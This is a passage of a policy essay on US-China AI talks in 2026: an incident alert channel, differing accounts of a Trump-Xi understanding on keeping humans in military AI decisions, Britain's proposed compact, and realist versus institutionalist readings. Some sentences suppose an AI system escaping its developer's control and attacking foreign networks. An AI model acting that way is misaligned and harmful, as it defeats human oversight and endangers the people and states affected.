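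Neither government accepted a limit on its models. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

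The incident channel could help if an AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking foreign networks, since a prompt warning might stop the victim from blaming the other government. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

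Earlier channels between the United States and China failed during crises. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours to answer the Americans. War on the Rocks suggests that American officials expect a hotline to bring a fast reply because the Soviet one did, while Beijing sees hotlines differently.

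Routine talks have a better record. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the two countries can sustain a dialogue that is regular and narrow and gives both sides something they want. They recommend learning from the two militaries' long-running talks on safety at sea. By these standards, an incident channel has better prospects than a broad negotiation about AI.

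### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways, using "SI" for super intelligence:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
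- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first would cover every decision, down to a single drone's choice of target. The second would cover only major actions, and the third only their start. A drone swarm that picked its own targets after a general ordered the attack would satisfy the third but violate the first.

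China has not confirmed any of the three. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a fuller Chinese account, adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence and that the two sides would write an action plan for stable relations. Neither account mentions military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent described, and the leaders may well have discussed it, but Xi's general remarks about human control don't commit China to anything on weapons.

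Even Bessent's account leaves much undefined. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Nobody has said which actions count as "major" or what a person has to do to be "involved." An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is, in a sense, involved. If David Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, that strike would have satisfied all three versions.

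No one could easily verify the promise either, because whether a drone waits for a human order depends on its software.

Britain wants more countries to make a similar commitment. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) on November 30, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is only a proposal so far. Independent checks would go further than anything Washington and Beijing have accepted, and they would fall into the dead zone if they covered military systems.

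### Do cheap promises count against realism?

Offensive realism best predicted the content of these agreements. The leading country refused limits to keep its lead, and its new rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The promises required very little change, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war or a major military operation on its own. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most of their agreements because most agreements require little that the states would not have done anyway. If both countries keep people in charge of nuclear launches, this will not show that the Lima statement restrained them.

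A promise reveals something about a state's intentions only if a state with bad intentions would be less likely to make it. Suppose American officials think there is a 40 percent chance that China sincerely wants restraint. If both a sincere and an insincere China would sign a statement, its signature leaves the figure at 40 percent. Now suppose a sincere China would accept inspections 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 10 percent of the time. If China accepted them, the chance that it was sincere would rise to

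(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 84 percent

Chinese officials could make the same calculation about the United States.

Institutionalists can reply that cooperation usually begins with steps that require little of either side, and that regular meetings give each side more to lose by cheating later. The order of events fits this, since talks came before the channel. But institutionalists also predict that such arrangements will change how governments behave, and two months is too short to tell. Defensive realism explains less of what happened, because the two governments agreed on accidents and human control, where they share a danger and don't need to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

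The incident channel could produce evidence against offensive realism. An honest alert would tell a rival that an American or Chinese laboratory had lost control of its own system, which a state that cared only about relative power would prefer to hide. If either government sent such a warning promptly, before the other found out for itself, that would be evidence that it was willing to cooperate even at some disadvantage to itself. Silence like that after the bombing in Belgrade would support the realists.

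The promise about military action is easy to keep partly because AI can't yet run a major operation alone. If armies come to believe that waiting for a person to decide loses battles, the promise will become harder to keep and will be a much better test of whether rivals will accept limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least put the understanding in writing.
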